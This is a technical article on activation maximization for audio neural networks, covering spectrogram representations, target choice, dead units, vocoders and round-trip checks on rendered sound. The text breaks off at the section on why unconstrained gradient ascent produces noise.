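# Activation maximization for audio neural networks and the priors that keep optimized sounds recognizable

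## Audio networks and the idea of activation maximization

Activation maximization is a way of studying a trained neural network by building an input that makes one unit respond as strongly as possible. A researcher picks the unit, keeps the network's weights fixed, and adjusts the input in small steps to increase the unit's response. A unit can be anything in the network with a numerical response: a neuron, a channel, the score for a class such as "dog bark", or a dictionary feature, which is one of the sparse directions that an auxiliary network, a sparse autoencoder, finds in the activations. If people recognize the resulting sound, it is a clue to what the unit detects.

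Activation maximization comes from research on images. When applied to audio networks without constraints, it usually produces noise that strongly activates the unit but that no listener can identify. Researchers therefore add a prior, a constraint that favours some inputs over others regardless of the unit. They may write the prior by hand or learn it from recordings. A recognizable result depends on both the unit and the prior, and it is rarely obvious how much each contributed.

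### Sound as numbers

A computer stores sound as samples, which are measurements of the signal taken at equal intervals. At 16,000 samples per second, a common rate for speech networks, one second of sound is a list of 16,000 numbers.

A simple test sound is a steady tone made of three sine waves, at 200, 400 and 600 Hz:

$$x[j]=\sum_{h=1}^{3}A_h\sin\!\left(2\pi\cdot 200h\cdot\frac{j}{16000}+\varphi_h\right)$$

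Here $j$ numbers the samples, $A_h$ is the strength of each wave and $\varphi_h$ is its starting point in the cycle. The component waves are the tone's partials, and a listener normally hears them as one note with a pitch of 200 Hz. The test tone repeats exactly every 80 samples, or 5 milliseconds. Real notes also consist of partials. Müller (2015), in *The Fourier Transform in a Nutshell*, analyses a piano note at 261.6 Hz and finds its second partial near 523 Hz.

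The Fourier transform splits a signal into its frequencies. Over a whole recording it gives an average: a spoken sentence comes out as a blend of all its speech sounds, as Aalto University's *Spectrogram and the STFT* points out. The short-time Fourier transform avoids this by cutting the signal into short overlapping windows and transforming each one:

$$X(\tau,k)=\sum_{j=0}^{N-1}x[j+\tau H]\,w[j]\,e^{-2\pi i jk/N}$$

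Here $\tau$ numbers the windows, $k$ numbers the frequencies, $N$ is the number of samples in a window, $H$ is the number of samples from one window's start to the next, and $w$ fades the edges of each window. A usual choice is a 25-millisecond window every 10 milliseconds. At 16,000 samples per second, this gives $N=400$ and $H=160$. The analysed frequencies are then 40 Hz apart, and the tone's partials fall exactly on $k=5$, 10 and 15. *Classic Spectrograms*, a page from CCRMA, Stanford's computer music centre, explains that window length controls this resolution. With 5-millisecond windows, the analysed frequencies would be 200 Hz apart and the three partials would merge.

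Each $X(\tau,k)$ is a complex number $a+bi$. Its magnitude, $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$, measures how strongly that frequency is present. Its phase, the angle of the number, gives the wave's position in its cycle at the start of the window. Delaying the test tone by 20 samples leaves every magnitude the same but shifts the phases of the three partials by 90, 180 and 270 degrees.

A spectrogram keeps the magnitudes, usually as logarithms, and drops the phases. Lecture slides from the University of Illinois explain that the ear is relatively insensitive to phase and that dropping it lets a network work with ordinary real numbers. The full complex transform has an exact inverse if the windows are suitable, as the documentation of SpeechBrain, a speech-processing toolkit, demonstrates. But turning a spectrogram back into sound requires a vocoder (an algorithm or network that converts spectrograms into waveforms)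 to supply the missing phases.

Most audio networks take in a mel-spectrogram, which pools the frequencies into bands spaced roughly as human pitch perception spaces them:

$$M(\tau,m)=\log\sum_k B_m(k)\,|X(\tau,k)|^2$$

$B_m(k)$ is the weight of frequency $k$ in band $m$. One widely used formula converts $f$ Hz to $2595\log_{10}(1+f/700)$ mels. The step from 200 to 400 Hz covers about 226 mels, while the step from 7,200 to 7,400 Hz covers only about 28. So the bands are narrow around the test tone's partials and wide at the high frequencies where hiss occurs.

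### Classifiers and encoders

An audio classifier turns a clip into scores for a fixed list of sounds. A typical one, the Audio Spectrogram Transformer described in *AST* (Gong, Chung and Glass, 2021), computes a 128-band mel-spectrogram, cuts it into overlapping squares of 16 by 16 values, and processes these with a transformer. It outputs 527 scores, one for each label in AudioSet, a collection of about two million ten-second YouTube clips. Each score passes separately through a sigmoid, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, so "speech" and "dog" can both score high on the same clip. *PANNs* (2019) covers a family of classifiers with the same 527 labels, including convolutional ones that take a coarser spectrogram as input, with 64 bands and 1,001 time steps for ten seconds of sound, or about 64,000 numbers.

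A speech encoder outputs a sequence of vectors for another system to use, not a classification. *wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) trained one directly on waveforms. Convolutional layers produce a vector about every 20 milliseconds, each computed from 400 samples, and a transformer then relates these vectors across the whole recording. Training needed no labels. The researchers masked stretches of the sequence, and the network had to pick the true content of a masked step from a set that also contained 100 distractors taken from elsewhere in the same utterance. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) instead trained Whisper, an encoder together with a decoder that writes text, on 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts. Whisper's encoder takes 30-second segments as 80-band mel-spectrograms.

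Encoders like Whisper's now also supply the audio input of speech language models, according to *AudioSAE* (Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes sparse autoencoders trained on every encoder layer of Whisper and of HuBERT, an encoder that learns from masked speech. Each autoencoder has eight times as many features as its layer has dimensions, with about 50 active at any moment.

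For activation maximization, classifiers and encoders differ mainly in how easily the result can be checked. A classifier's output units have names, so if the optimized sound for "dog bark" is nothing like a dog, anyone can hear that something has gone wrong. An encoder layer doesn't allow this check, because nobody knows in advance what its 412th dimension, for example, should sound like.

### Climbing the gradient

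Let $a(x)$ be the response of the chosen unit to the input $x$. The gradient $\nabla a(x)$ lists, for every number in the input, how fast the response would rise if that number rose slightly. Activation maximization begins with some $x_0$, often random noise, and repeats

$$x_{n+1}=x_n+\eta\,\nabla a(x_n)$$

where $n$ counts the steps and $\eta$ is the step size. The gradient comes from backpropagation, the procedure that trains networks, except that here the weights stay fixed and the input changes. The loop ends when the response reaches a target or stops rising, or after a set number of steps. The rule is still in use in this form: Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, ran it for 1,000 steps per image on convolutional networks and a vision transformer.

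The name goes back to Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, a technical report from the University of Montreal. Their version holds the size of the input fixed:

$$x^*=\arg\max_{\|x\|=\rho}a(x)$$

A unit with a linear response, $a(x)=w\cdot x$, as in a first layer before any nonlinearity, shows why the input's norm must be limited. The gradient is $w$ everywhere, so every step adds more of $w$, and the response grows without limit as the input gets louder. If the norm is fixed at $\rho$ (for a waveform, this fixes the total energy), the best input is $w$ scaled to that norm. A first-layer unit whose weights trace a 200 Hz sine wave over 400 samples therefore yields a 200 Hz sine wave, which correctly shows what the unit responds to. In deeper units, the gradient changes with $x$, so gradient ascent may stop at a local maximum that depends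 on the starting input.

In 2009, Erhan and colleagues applied activation maximization to small networks trained on handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels and on image patches of 12 by 12. They started from random pixels and, after each step, rescaled the image to the average norm of the training data. Most of nine random starts led to roughly the same pattern, and some units in the third layer produced shapes like digits. On patches of 20 by 20 pixels, the search no longer converged on a single pattern, which the group attributed to the greater complexity of the images. Such a patch has 400 values, as many as a 25-millisecond window of sound at 16,000 samples per second. The number of values is a crude measure of complexity, but a full second of audio has 16,000, far more than the images on which the original method gave consistent results.

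*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) visualizes image classifiers and credits the 2009 report with gradient ascent in image space. In *Inceptionism*, a Google blog post, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) started from random noise and tweaked it towards a class such as "banana". By their account, this did not work very well until they required the image to have statistics like those of natural images, such as correlated neighbouring pixels. With that constraint, the method exposed a flaw in what the network had learned. The images for "dumbbell" kept including a muscular arm, presumably because the training photographs showed dumbbells in use. The pictures people remember as DeepDream come from a variant that starts from a photograph and amplifies whatever a whole layer responds to, so that clouds turn into birds.

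The 2009 report assumed that people could view the inputs and find them meaningful, and its experiments used only images. Few people can identify a sound from its spectrogram, so researchers have to convert an optimized spectrogram to audio and play it to a listener before anyone can judge it. A listener may then mistake a flaw in the conversion for a property of the unit.

### What the method is not

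It is easy to confuse activation maximization with three other procedures, two of which use nearly the same code.

Searching for dataset examples means running a collection of recordings through the network and keeping those that excite the unit most, without optimizing the input. Recent audio work relies heavily on this method. Aparin and colleagues inspected the samples from a reference set of 1,000 that most strongly activated their features. *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* (2026) describes each of 32 hidden neurons by contrasting the clips that reach at least 60% of the neuron's highest response with those that stay at or below 20%. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) uses class labels. For each neuron, it computes the share of clips in every sound class that produce a positive response, rescales the shares to sum to one, and takes their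 entropy. The entropy is zero for a neuron that responds positively to only one class and highest for one that does so equally often for all classes.

These examples are real sounds, which avoids many problems, but they also include everything else on the recording. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, describe a unit that responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, where the photograph alone doesn't show whether the bird or the branch matters. Audio has the same problem if every barking dog in a collection was recorded with wind on the microphone. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the journal *Distill*, argues that optimization can separate what causes a response from what merely occurs alongside it, since nothing drives it to add wind that does not raise the response. The article also acknowledges an advantage of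 real examples, which are varied and include weak responses as well as strong ones, while gradient ascent usually produces one extreme case.

Like activation maximization, feature inversion optimizes the input, but it looks for one that reproduces the activations $\Phi(x_0)$ of a given sound $x_0$ at some layer, for example by minimizing $\|\Phi(x)-\Phi(x_0)\|^2$. The result shows what information about that sound survives up to that layer. Inversion penalizes activations that overshoot their targets, whereas activation maximization has no original sound to match, so a higher response is always better.

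An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a real input that alters the network's output. Nguyen and colleagues mention an image of a school bus that a network labels "ostrich" after a slight change. The gradient can be the same one used in activation maximization, but the search starts from a real input, limits how far that input may move, and the goal is to fool the network rather than understand it. Zhu and Cangelosi use activation maximization to generate adversarial images. The bare update rule does not prevent activation maximization from producing adversarial inputs, which a network classifies confidently for reasons a person cannot perceive.

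### Adding a prior

Steering the search away from such inputs is the prior's job, and probability theory gives a compact way to write it down. Let $y$ stand for the event that the unit is active. The joint probability of an input and this event is $p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$, so by Bayes' rule the most probable input, given that the unit is active, is the one that maximizes $\log p(y\mid x)+\log p(x)$. Put the unit's response in place of the first term and add a weight to the second:

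$$x^*=\arg\max_x\;\bigl[a(x)+\lambda\log p(x)\bigr]$$

As before, $x$ is the input and $a(x)$ the unit's response to it. $p(x)$ is the probability density that the prior assigns to the input, high for plausible sounds and low for implausible ones, without any reference to the unit. $\lambda$ sets how much plausibility counts against response. The update rule gains a matching term:

$$x_{n+1}=x_n+\eta\,\bigl[\nabla a(x_n)+\lambda\,\nabla\log p(x_n)\bigr]$$

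The Bayesian interpretation is exact only if $a(x)$ is a log-probability and $\lambda$ is 1. Nguyen and colleagues note that most studies have instead used raw activations, which work well in practice but are not quite the right term. With raw activations, the experimenter adjusts $\lambda$ until the results look or sound acceptable.

Very different constraints fit this form. A uniform $p(x)$ has zero gradient and leaves the plain update rule unchanged, so omitting the prior amounts to treating all inputs as equally likely. Subtracting a penalty $R(x)$ from the objective, for example to discourage abrupt changes, corresponds to $p(x)\propto e^{-R(x)}$. At the opposite extreme from a uniform prior, one that gives zero probability to everything outside a collection of recordings turns activation maximization into a search for dataset examples. *Feature Visualization* places image methods on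 a similar spectrum, from adversarial inputs to the dataset, and warns that with strong learned priors it may be unclear which parts of a result came from the network.

A Gaussian prior centred on zero is fairly weak. Its logarithm is $-\|x\|^2/2\sigma^2$ plus a constant, where $\sigma$ sets the typical size of a sample, and its gradient pulls every sample of a waveform towards zero. For the linear unit $a(x)=w\cdot x$, the optimum is $(\sigma^2/\lambda)\,w$, so doubling $\lambda$ halves the amplitude without changing the shape of the wave. The prior depends on $x$ only through its total energy. The tone at 200, 400 and 600 Hz and a burst of hiss with the same energy therefore have the same $\log p(x)$, and only the unit's response determines which scores higher.

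## Choosing the unit to excite and the representation to optimize

Before starting the search, an experimenter must choose which response $a$ to maximize and how to represent the input $x$. Several of a classifier's values could count as its response to "dog bark", and the input can be a waveform, a spectrogram or a mel-spectrogram. Some of these choices stop gradient ascent at its first step, while others let it finish with an array of numbers that no sound could produce.

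### Possible targets

Most audio networks turn a clip into a sequence of vectors, one per time step, or frame. Write $h_{t,c}(x)$ for channel $c$ at frame $t$ of some layer. The image targets listed in *Feature Visualization* then have direct counterparts in sound:

- A neuron at one moment: $a(x)=h_{t,c}(x)$ for a fixed frame $t$.
- A channel averaged over the clip: $a(x)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}h_{t,c}(x)$, where $T$ is the number of frames.
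- A class score: either the logit $z_k(x)$, which is the raw score for class $k$, or the probability that a sigmoid or softmax computes from it.

Dictionary features need one more step, because a sparse autoencoder computes them from the whole vector $h_t$ at a frame:

$$f_i(x)=\sigma\bigl(w_i\cdot h_t(x)+b_i\bigr)$$

Here $w_i$ and $b_i$ are the weights and offset that the autoencoder learned for feature $i$, and $\sigma$ is a function that sets most features to zero. Aparin and colleagues use this formula for Whisper and HuBERT, and *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) uses it for Whisper. Researchers use dictionary features because single neurons often respond to unrelated things. One image neuron in *Feature Visualization* responds to two kinds of animal face and to car bodies, so a single optimized image for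 it would be misleading. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) presents optimized images for dictionary features of an image classifier, alongside dataset examples.

### Before or after the final nonlinearity

A class probability looks like the natural target, but it is usually a poor one. With a sigmoid output, $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_x\,p=p(1-p)\,\nabla_x\,z$$

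The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when the logit $z$ is 0 and about 0.000045 when it is 10. Above a logit of about 17, 32-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds $p$ to exactly 1, so the computed gradient is zero. The factor is equally small at $-10$, so a search that starts from a sound to which the classifier gives a very low probability also barely moves.

*GAN-Based Generation and Automatic Selection of Explanations for Neural Networks* (Mishra, Stoller and colleagues, 2019) maximizes a singing-voice detector's logit because the detector's output reached 0 or 1 after very few steps. The logit's gradient, $\nabla_x z$, lacks the factor that shrinks as the output nears 0 or 1.

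Another option is to maximize the logarithm of the probability, which is the term that appears in Bayes' rule. Its gradient is $(1-p)\,\nabla_x z$, which is close to $\nabla_x z$ when $p$ is near 0 and shrinks toward zero only as $p$ approaches 1, slowing the search. A logit can keep growing without this slowdown. Raising it from 10 to 20 changes the probability by less than 0.00005 but increases the objective as much as raising it from 0 to 10. An experimenter who maximizes logits therefore has to decide when to stop, and the logits of real recordings are a sensible guide.

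A softmax creates another problem by making the classes compete. In a classifier with only two classes, "yes" and "no", the probability of "yes" is a sigmoid of $z_{\text{yes}}-z_{\text{no}}$, so lowering the "no" logit by one increases that probability exactly as much as raising the "yes" logit by one. The search may therefore return a sound that is very unlike "no" but not much like "yes". AudioSet classifiers avoid this because they use a separate sigmoid for each class.

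*Feature Visualization* reports that optimizing logits produces better-looking images than optimizing softmax probabilities, but does not settle why. The standard explanation is competition between classes, but the softmax may instead be hard to optimize through. The article adds that probabilities can work well when a strong generative model serves as the prior. The *Feature Visualization* page in the Xplique toolkit's documentation also recommends removing the softmax.

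### One moment or the whole clip

Suppose a convolutional channel responds to clicks. The channel computes each frame of its output by applying the same weights to a different stretch of the sound, called that frame's receptive field. If the target is a single frame, samples outside its receptive field have zero gradient and keep their starting values. Optimization therefore produces one click within that stretch, surrounded by the initial noise.

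Averaging a channel's activation over time changes which sound maximizes the objective. If the channel detects clicks, a click at any frame raises the average equally, so the optimizer keeps adding clicks until they begin to interfere with one another. The result is a rattle that sounds much the same throughout. If the channel detects onsets, the result is a steady pulse, because each onset must follow a quiet gap. In both cases the repetition comes from the averaging, so it isn't evidence that the channel detects rhythm.

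Work on speech textures shows what averaging over time discards. In *On Using Backpropagation for Speech Texture Generation and Voice Conversion*, Chorowski, Weiss and colleagues (2017) used recordings of a speaker to compute how strongly pairs of activations in a speech recognition network occurred together, averaged over all frames. They then optimized a new waveform to match those averages. This method matches statistics instead of maximizing a unit, but it averages over time in the same way. The waveforms sounded like babble in the speaker's voice. With the first layer alone, the babble had the right pitch and harmonics but little structure in time. Adding five deeper layers, whose receptive fields span tens of frames, made word boundaries audible, but the speech was still unintelligible.

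An average is also the same for a faint response in 100 frames as for a response 100 times stronger in a single frame. With the maximum over time instead, only the strongest frame receives a gradient, and the search produces an event again. The starting noise then determines where in the clip the event occurs.

A single frame from an early layer often covers too little sound to judge by ear. In the convolutional part of wav2vec 2.0, one frame depends on 25 milliseconds of sound, about the length of a click. Maximizing the unit's average activation over a short run of frames gives the listener more to hear without filling the whole clip.

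### Units that start switched off

Gradient ascent can't increase a dictionary feature that is off, because its gradient is zero. With a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, $f_i$ is zero whenever the pre-activation $w_i\cdot h_t+b_i$ is negative, and a small change to the sound leaves it at zero. Other dictionaries use TopK, which keeps only the $k$ largest pre-activations and sets the rest to zero, so even a feature with a positive pre-activation can be off.

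Features are normally in this state at the start of a search. In the dictionaries that Aparin and colleagues trained on the small Whisper model, the average feature is active in less than 1% of frames, and random noise is unlikely to activate it.

The usual remedy is to maximize the pre-activation, whose gradient does not vanish at the threshold. *SALVE* (2025) shows why this works, using an unusual autoencoder. Its encoder is linear, with no ReLU, so an inactive feature still has a gradient and the search can start from random pixels. A penalty during training keeps the features small. The experiments used image networks (a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer) and added smoothness penalties and random transformations.

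With TopK, increasing the pre-activation of feature $i$ may not turn the feature on, because the same change may raise competing pre-activations even more. Subtracting the $k$-th largest pre-activation from the target avoids this, and computing the actual $f_i$ at the end shows whether the feature is on.

Some features stay below their threshold for every input in an evaluation set. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls these features dead. It splits a feature's pre-activation into a constant part, set by the layer's average activation, and a part that varies with the input. If the average is large compared with the variation, the constant part can hold the feature below its threshold for every input. Gradient ascent on the pre-activation may still activate such a feature, but the resulting sound is weak evidence of how the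 network processes ordinary recordings.

ReLUs inside the network cause similar trouble. Linse, Barth and Martinetz (2024), in *Leaky ReLUs That Differ in Forward and Backward Pass Facilitate Activation Maximization*, demonstrate it with a function that adds up the ReLUs of all pixels, each between $-1$ and 1. The best image is entirely white, with every pixel at 1, but a pixel that starts below zero has no gradient and never moves. Leaky ReLUs, which give negative inputs a small slope $s$ instead of zero, don't fully solve the problem. In another of their examples, each pixel contributes

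$$\mathrm{LReLU}_s(x)+\mathrm{LReLU}_s(-px)$$

With $p=0.2$ and $s=0.1$, a pixel that starts above zero rises to 1 and contributes 0.98, while one that starts below zero falls to $-1$ and contributes only 0.1.

Their remedy computes the response with the original ReLUs but the gradient with leaky ones. On an image classifier, this raised the mean class score after 500 steps from about 300 to about 330 without regularization. When the leaky slope was too steep, images optimized for the class "poncho" turned into animal faces, so altering the gradient can add unrelated content to the result. The Python package visual makes a more limited change. For the first 16 steps, if the normal gradient at a ReLU is entirely zero, it passes through the part of the gradient that would push inactive units upwards.

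wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper use a smoother function, the GELU, in their convolutional layers. It has a less obvious trap. The GELU's lowest output is about $-0.17$, at an input of about $-0.75$, and below that point the output rises back towards zero as the input falls. Gradient ascent on the output of a strongly inactive unit therefore pushes the unit even further from firing. Maximizing the value before the GELU avoids the problem.

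Another remedy is to start from a recording that already activates the unit. The evidence that starting points matter for dictionary features comes mainly from text. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) searched for prompts that maximize dictionary features of the language model Gemma 2 2B, some of which respond to a single word fragment. In one test of an existing search method, starting from fluent text led to higher activations than starting from random fragments in 62% of cases. Runs from the same prompt also reached very different activations, with a median spread equal to 20% of the highest activation found in the dataset. These percentages may not carry over to audio, because text comes in discrete pieces and sound does not. But a feature that responds to very few inputs is hard to find from a random start in audio too.

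*Finding the DeepDream for Time Series* (2024) describes a method for time-varying signals that takes less computation: restarting from a new random input whenever the response stops changing. This helps if a fair share of random inputs have a usable gradient. For a feature that is inactive on nearly all noise, a real clip is a better starting point.

The disadvantage of starting from a real clip is that much of it may survive the optimization. Soomro, Kanervisto and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debugging Deep Neural Networks by Generating Speech Utterances*, trained a classifier on 35 spoken commands and maximized its class scores starting from real utterances. Listeners rated the clarity of the results at 3.58 out of 5 on average, close to the maximum of about 4 that the paper's method of producing audio allowed. The starting recordings were already clear speech, so the rating shows mostly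 that the optimization didn't destroy them. To learn about the unit, an experimenter has to listen for what changed between the starting clip and the optimized one.

### What speech encoders add

wav2vec 2.0 takes a waveform, which Baevski and colleagues rescale to zero mean and unit variance before it enters the network. Doubling the volume therefore leaves every activation unchanged, and the fixed-norm rule of 2009 is unnecessary. But the experimenter has to include the rescaling in every step of the search. Without it, the input can drift to amplitudes that the network never received in training.

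Each vector from the convolutional layers depends on 400 samples, and the window moves 320 samples between vectors, so neighbouring receptive fields share only 80. For a unit in these layers, the experimenter knows exactly which samples the gradient can change.

The transformer removes that guarantee. Before its first block, another convolution adds information about position from 128 neighbouring frames, about 2.6 seconds. Attention then connects every frame to every other. A unit at the one-second mark can therefore have a gradient with respect to samples at three seconds, and the search may raise the unit's response by changing those samples. The sound at the chosen moment may then be only part of what activates the unit, or none of it. Keeping the rest of the clip fixed prevents this, but the optimized sound then depends on what the rest contains.

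*Comparative Analysis of Audio Feature Extraction for Real-Time Talking Portrait Synthesis* (2024) describes the input to the smallest Whisper model as a mel-spectrogram with 25-millisecond windows every 10 milliseconds and values scaled to a mean near zero. *WhiSQA* (2025) reports that the spectrogram passes through a convolution, a GELU and a positional encoding before the transformer, and that Whisper pads shorter audio to 30 seconds. With 80 bands, a 30-second input contains 240,000 values. A 1.6-second sound occupies 12,800 of them, and the other 227,200 are padding. If the search can change the padding, most of the values it adjusts lie outside the sound under study, so the experimenter should hold the padding fixed.

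Because of the position codes, Whisper also processes a bark at two seconds slightly differently from a bark at twenty seconds, so a result for a unit at one frame may not hold at another. Repeating the search at several positions shows how much the result depends on position.

An experimenter can change an encoder's input format by putting a fixed calculation before it. *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025) places an inverse short-time Fourier transform before wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, so that the input becomes a spectrogram. The windows start 320 samples apart, which gives the spectrogram the same 20-millisecond frames as the encoder. The paper studies which parts of an existing recording affect a prediction, so the phases come from the recording. Activation maximization from noise has no recording, so the search has to find phases as well as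 magnitudes.

### Counting the free numbers

The singing-voice detector that Mishra and colleagues studied takes excerpts of 1.6 seconds, sampled at 22,050 Hz. Its windows are 1,024 samples long and start 315 samples apart. Each window has 513 distinct frequencies, which the detector pools into 80 mel bands over 115 frames. The same excerpt gives the search very different numbers of values to adjust:

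| Representation | Free numbers in 1.6 s | Is every array a possible sound? | Needed to hear the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waveform | 35,280 | Yes, within the playable range | Nothing |
| Magnitude spectrogram | 115 × 513 = 58,995 | No | Phases |
| Mel-spectrogram | 115 × 80 = 9,200 | No | Detail within each band, and phases |

The magnitude spectrogram has 59,000 values, but the waveform it came from has only about 35,000 samples. Those samples can't produce every combination of magnitudes, so almost no array of 59,000 values is the spectrogram of a sound. An array is consistent if some waveform produces it exactly.

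This is because the windows overlap. With a window of 1,024 samples and a step of 315, every sample in a window also lies in the window before it or the one after it. If all the samples in both neighbours are zero, the window between them must be silent too. No waveform therefore has a spectrogram with one loud column between two silent ones, but gradient ascent on the magnitudes can easily produce such a spectrogram.

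The values in a mel-spectrogram can't vary independently, because its frames come from overlapping windows and neighbouring bands usually share frequencies. Counting values doesn't reveal this constraint, since a mel-spectrogram has fewer values than the waveform and many waveforms share the same mel-spectrogram. When Soomro and colleagues optimized mel-spectrograms using the classifier alone, the optimization could change single cells, which they call unnatural for speech. No sound can produce a single bright cell surrounded by silence, however strongly the classifier responds to it.

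Optimizing a mel-spectrogram still has practical advantages. When the network takes one as input, the gradient has the shortest path to it, and the search covers 9,200 numbers instead of 35,280. The search also doesn't have to find phases, which the network never receives. However, the optimized array may not correspond exactly to any sound, and a listener can hear only an approximation of it.

### Carrying the gradient back to the waveform

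The alternative is to treat the spectrogram calculation as the first layers of the network. Every step has a gradient or can be modified to have one. In the front end that Chorowski and colleagues built, the Fourier transform and the pooling into bands are both multiplications by fixed matrices, which gradients pass through easily. The exact magnitude of a Fourier value $a+bi$ has no derivative at zero, so they replaced it with $\sqrt{\varepsilon+a^2+b^2}$, where $\varepsilon=0.001$. Their network also takes the differences between neighbouring frames, and the differences of those differences, as extra inputs. Backpropagation through the whole calculation shows how to change each sample of the waveform. Because the search changes the waveform itself, the spectrogram inside the network always belongs to a real sound and is therefore consistent.

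Feather and McDermott, in *Sonification of Auditory Models via Synthesis of Statistically Matched Stimuli*, also optimize the waveform directly, to avoid the artifacts that can arise when a researcher imposes statistics on a spectrogram-like array and then has to invert it. They synthesize sounds whose responses in a model of hearing match chosen statistics, and the model's front end imitates the filters of the inner ear.

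A search that optimizes a waveform can't start from complete silence. A waveform $x$ and its upside-down copy $-x$ have the same spectrogram, so by symmetry the gradient at silence is zero. The search has to start from some other sound, and parts of that sound may stay in the result. For example, the singing-voice detector's bands end at 8,000 Hz, but its audio can contain frequencies up to 11,025 Hz. If the search starts from white noise, the gradient doesn't change the noise above 8,000 Hz, so a listener would hear hiss that had no effect on the network. Filtering the audio before playback removes this hiss.

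Deep layers may also leave loudness poorly constrained. When Chorowski and colleagues reconstructed speech from the fully connected layers of their network, they had to penalize frame-by-frame differences in loudness between the reconstruction and the original recording. They suspect that these layers had become partly insensitive to volume, since the network gave the same output for silence and for white noise at several levels. Activation maximization has no original recording to match, so when it targets a deep unit, the loudness of the result may depend on the starting noise.

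The same group compared optimizing the waveform with optimizing a spectrogram and then converting it to sound. They got the best results by optimizing the spectrogram, converting it, and then continuing to optimize the waveform. Plausibly, the spectrogram stage determines how energy should be distributed over time and frequency without having to find phases, and the waveform stage corrects any inconsistencies. The procedure took several thousand steps, and the researchers judged their synthesized speech to be of relatively low quality.

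### What a vocoder contributes

If the search ends with a spectrogram, a vocoder has to turn it into sound. The Griffin-Lim algorithm does this without training. It starts with arbitrary phases, converts the result to a waveform and computes that waveform's spectrogram. It then keeps the new phases, restores the desired magnitudes and repeats. The mismatch between desired and actual magnitudes never grows, but it can't reach zero if no waveform has exactly the desired magnitudes. The results often sound metallic or blurred. A mel-spectrogram must first be converted by spreading 80 band energies over 513 frequencies, even though it doesn't specify how the energy is distributed within each band.

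A neural vocoder learns from recordings how to convert a mel-spectrogram into a waveform. It usually sounds more natural because it fills in missing detail with what was common in its training data. It therefore adds a second prior. Given the optimized mel-spectrogram $M$, the vocoder draws a waveform from a learned distribution $p_V(x\mid M)$. The objective does not include this distribution, and a paper may describe its other prior in detail but mention the vocoder only as a playback tool.

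Soomro and colleagues used WaveNet, a neural vocoder, trained on the LJSpeech corpus, in which one woman reads English aloud. Their classifier was trained on 2,618 speakers. If an optimized command comes out in a woman's voice, that is therefore not evidence about which voices the classifier responds to most strongly. A vocoder trained only on speech would also be a poor choice for a unit that detects rain or a violin, because it has never been trained to produce those sounds.

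A speech-trained vocoder can determine whose voice a listener hears and smooth over defects, but in this experiment it did not produce intelligible words from spectrograms that the group had optimized from noise without a further prior. Listeners mostly rated those as containing no speech. The vocoder also reduced the quality of good material, since even real utterances scored no higher than about 4 after passing through it.

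Two comparisons help isolate the learned vocoder's effect. Rendering the same spectrogram with Griffin-Lim shows which qualities depend on the vocoder. Rendering random spectrograms with similar overall energy shows what the vocoder produces when its input has not been optimized for any unit. If the random spectrograms also sound like murmuring speech, a murmur in the optimized result is weak evidence about the unit.

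### Feeding the sound back

A direct test for losses in rendering is to put the finished audio through the network again. The experimenter computes the rendered sound's spectrogram exactly as the network's own front end would and measures the unit's response. Because logits have no natural zero, the fraction of the gain that survives is more informative than a plain ratio:

$$r=\frac{a(\hat{x})-a_0}{a(x^*)-a_0}$$

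Here $x^*$ is the optimized spectrogram, $\hat{x}$ is the spectrogram of the rendered sound, and $a_0$ is the average response to the starting noise. A value near 1 means that rendering preserved almost all of the gain, while a value near 0 means that the unit barely responds to the sound the listener hears, even if it responded strongly to the optimized spectrogram.

Suppose the starting noise gives a "dog bark" logit of $-7$, the optimized spectrogram gives 30 and the rendered sound gives 6. Then $r$ is $13/37$, or about 0.35, so nearly two thirds of the gain was lost when the vocoder turned the spectrogram into sound. But if real barks in the dataset score between 4 and 8, the rendered sound still excites the unit as strongly as a real bark, so the comparison with real recordings matters as much as the fraction. Cardoso and colleagues use a similar measure for text, dividing the optimized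 activation by the highest one found in a dataset.

Soomro and colleagues ran a second classifier on their optimized spectrograms, but their listeners heard audio that WaveNet made from those spectrograms. The classifier's scores therefore do not measure how much evidence for a command remained in what people heard.

A high $r$ may be partly due to the vocoder. If the vocoder adds speech-like detail and the unit responds to speech, rendering may raise the response and give an $r$ above 1. Sending the random spectrograms from the earlier comparison through the same loop shows how much response the vocoder can generate by itself. Real recordings can also be passed through the vocoder, and any drop in their scores measures the damage that rendering does to a sound known to be consistent.

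Even a directly optimized waveform is worth putting through this check after it is saved. Audio files usually limit samples to a fixed range, which a search without that limit can exceed. Clipping the peaks adds new frequencies, and lowering the volume instead can change the response of any network that does not normalize its input.

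## Why unconstrained gradient ascent produces noise

Gradient ascent without a prior finds exactly the pattern that a linear unit detects, and a few experiments on the early layers of audio networks have come close to this result. In deeper layers, it usually produces noise. Researchers have proposed several explanations, some better supported than others.

### The case that works

Under a fixed energy budget, $\|x\|=\rho$, the best input to a linear unit $a(x)=w\cdot x$ is its own filter $w$, scaled to that budget. The reason is that the response depends only on the lengths of the two vectors and on the angle $\theta$ between them:

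$$a(x)=\|w\|\,\|x\|\cos\theta=\rho\,\|w\|\cos\theta$$

Neither length can change, so the response is highest when $\theta$ is zero and $x$ points in the same direction as $w$.

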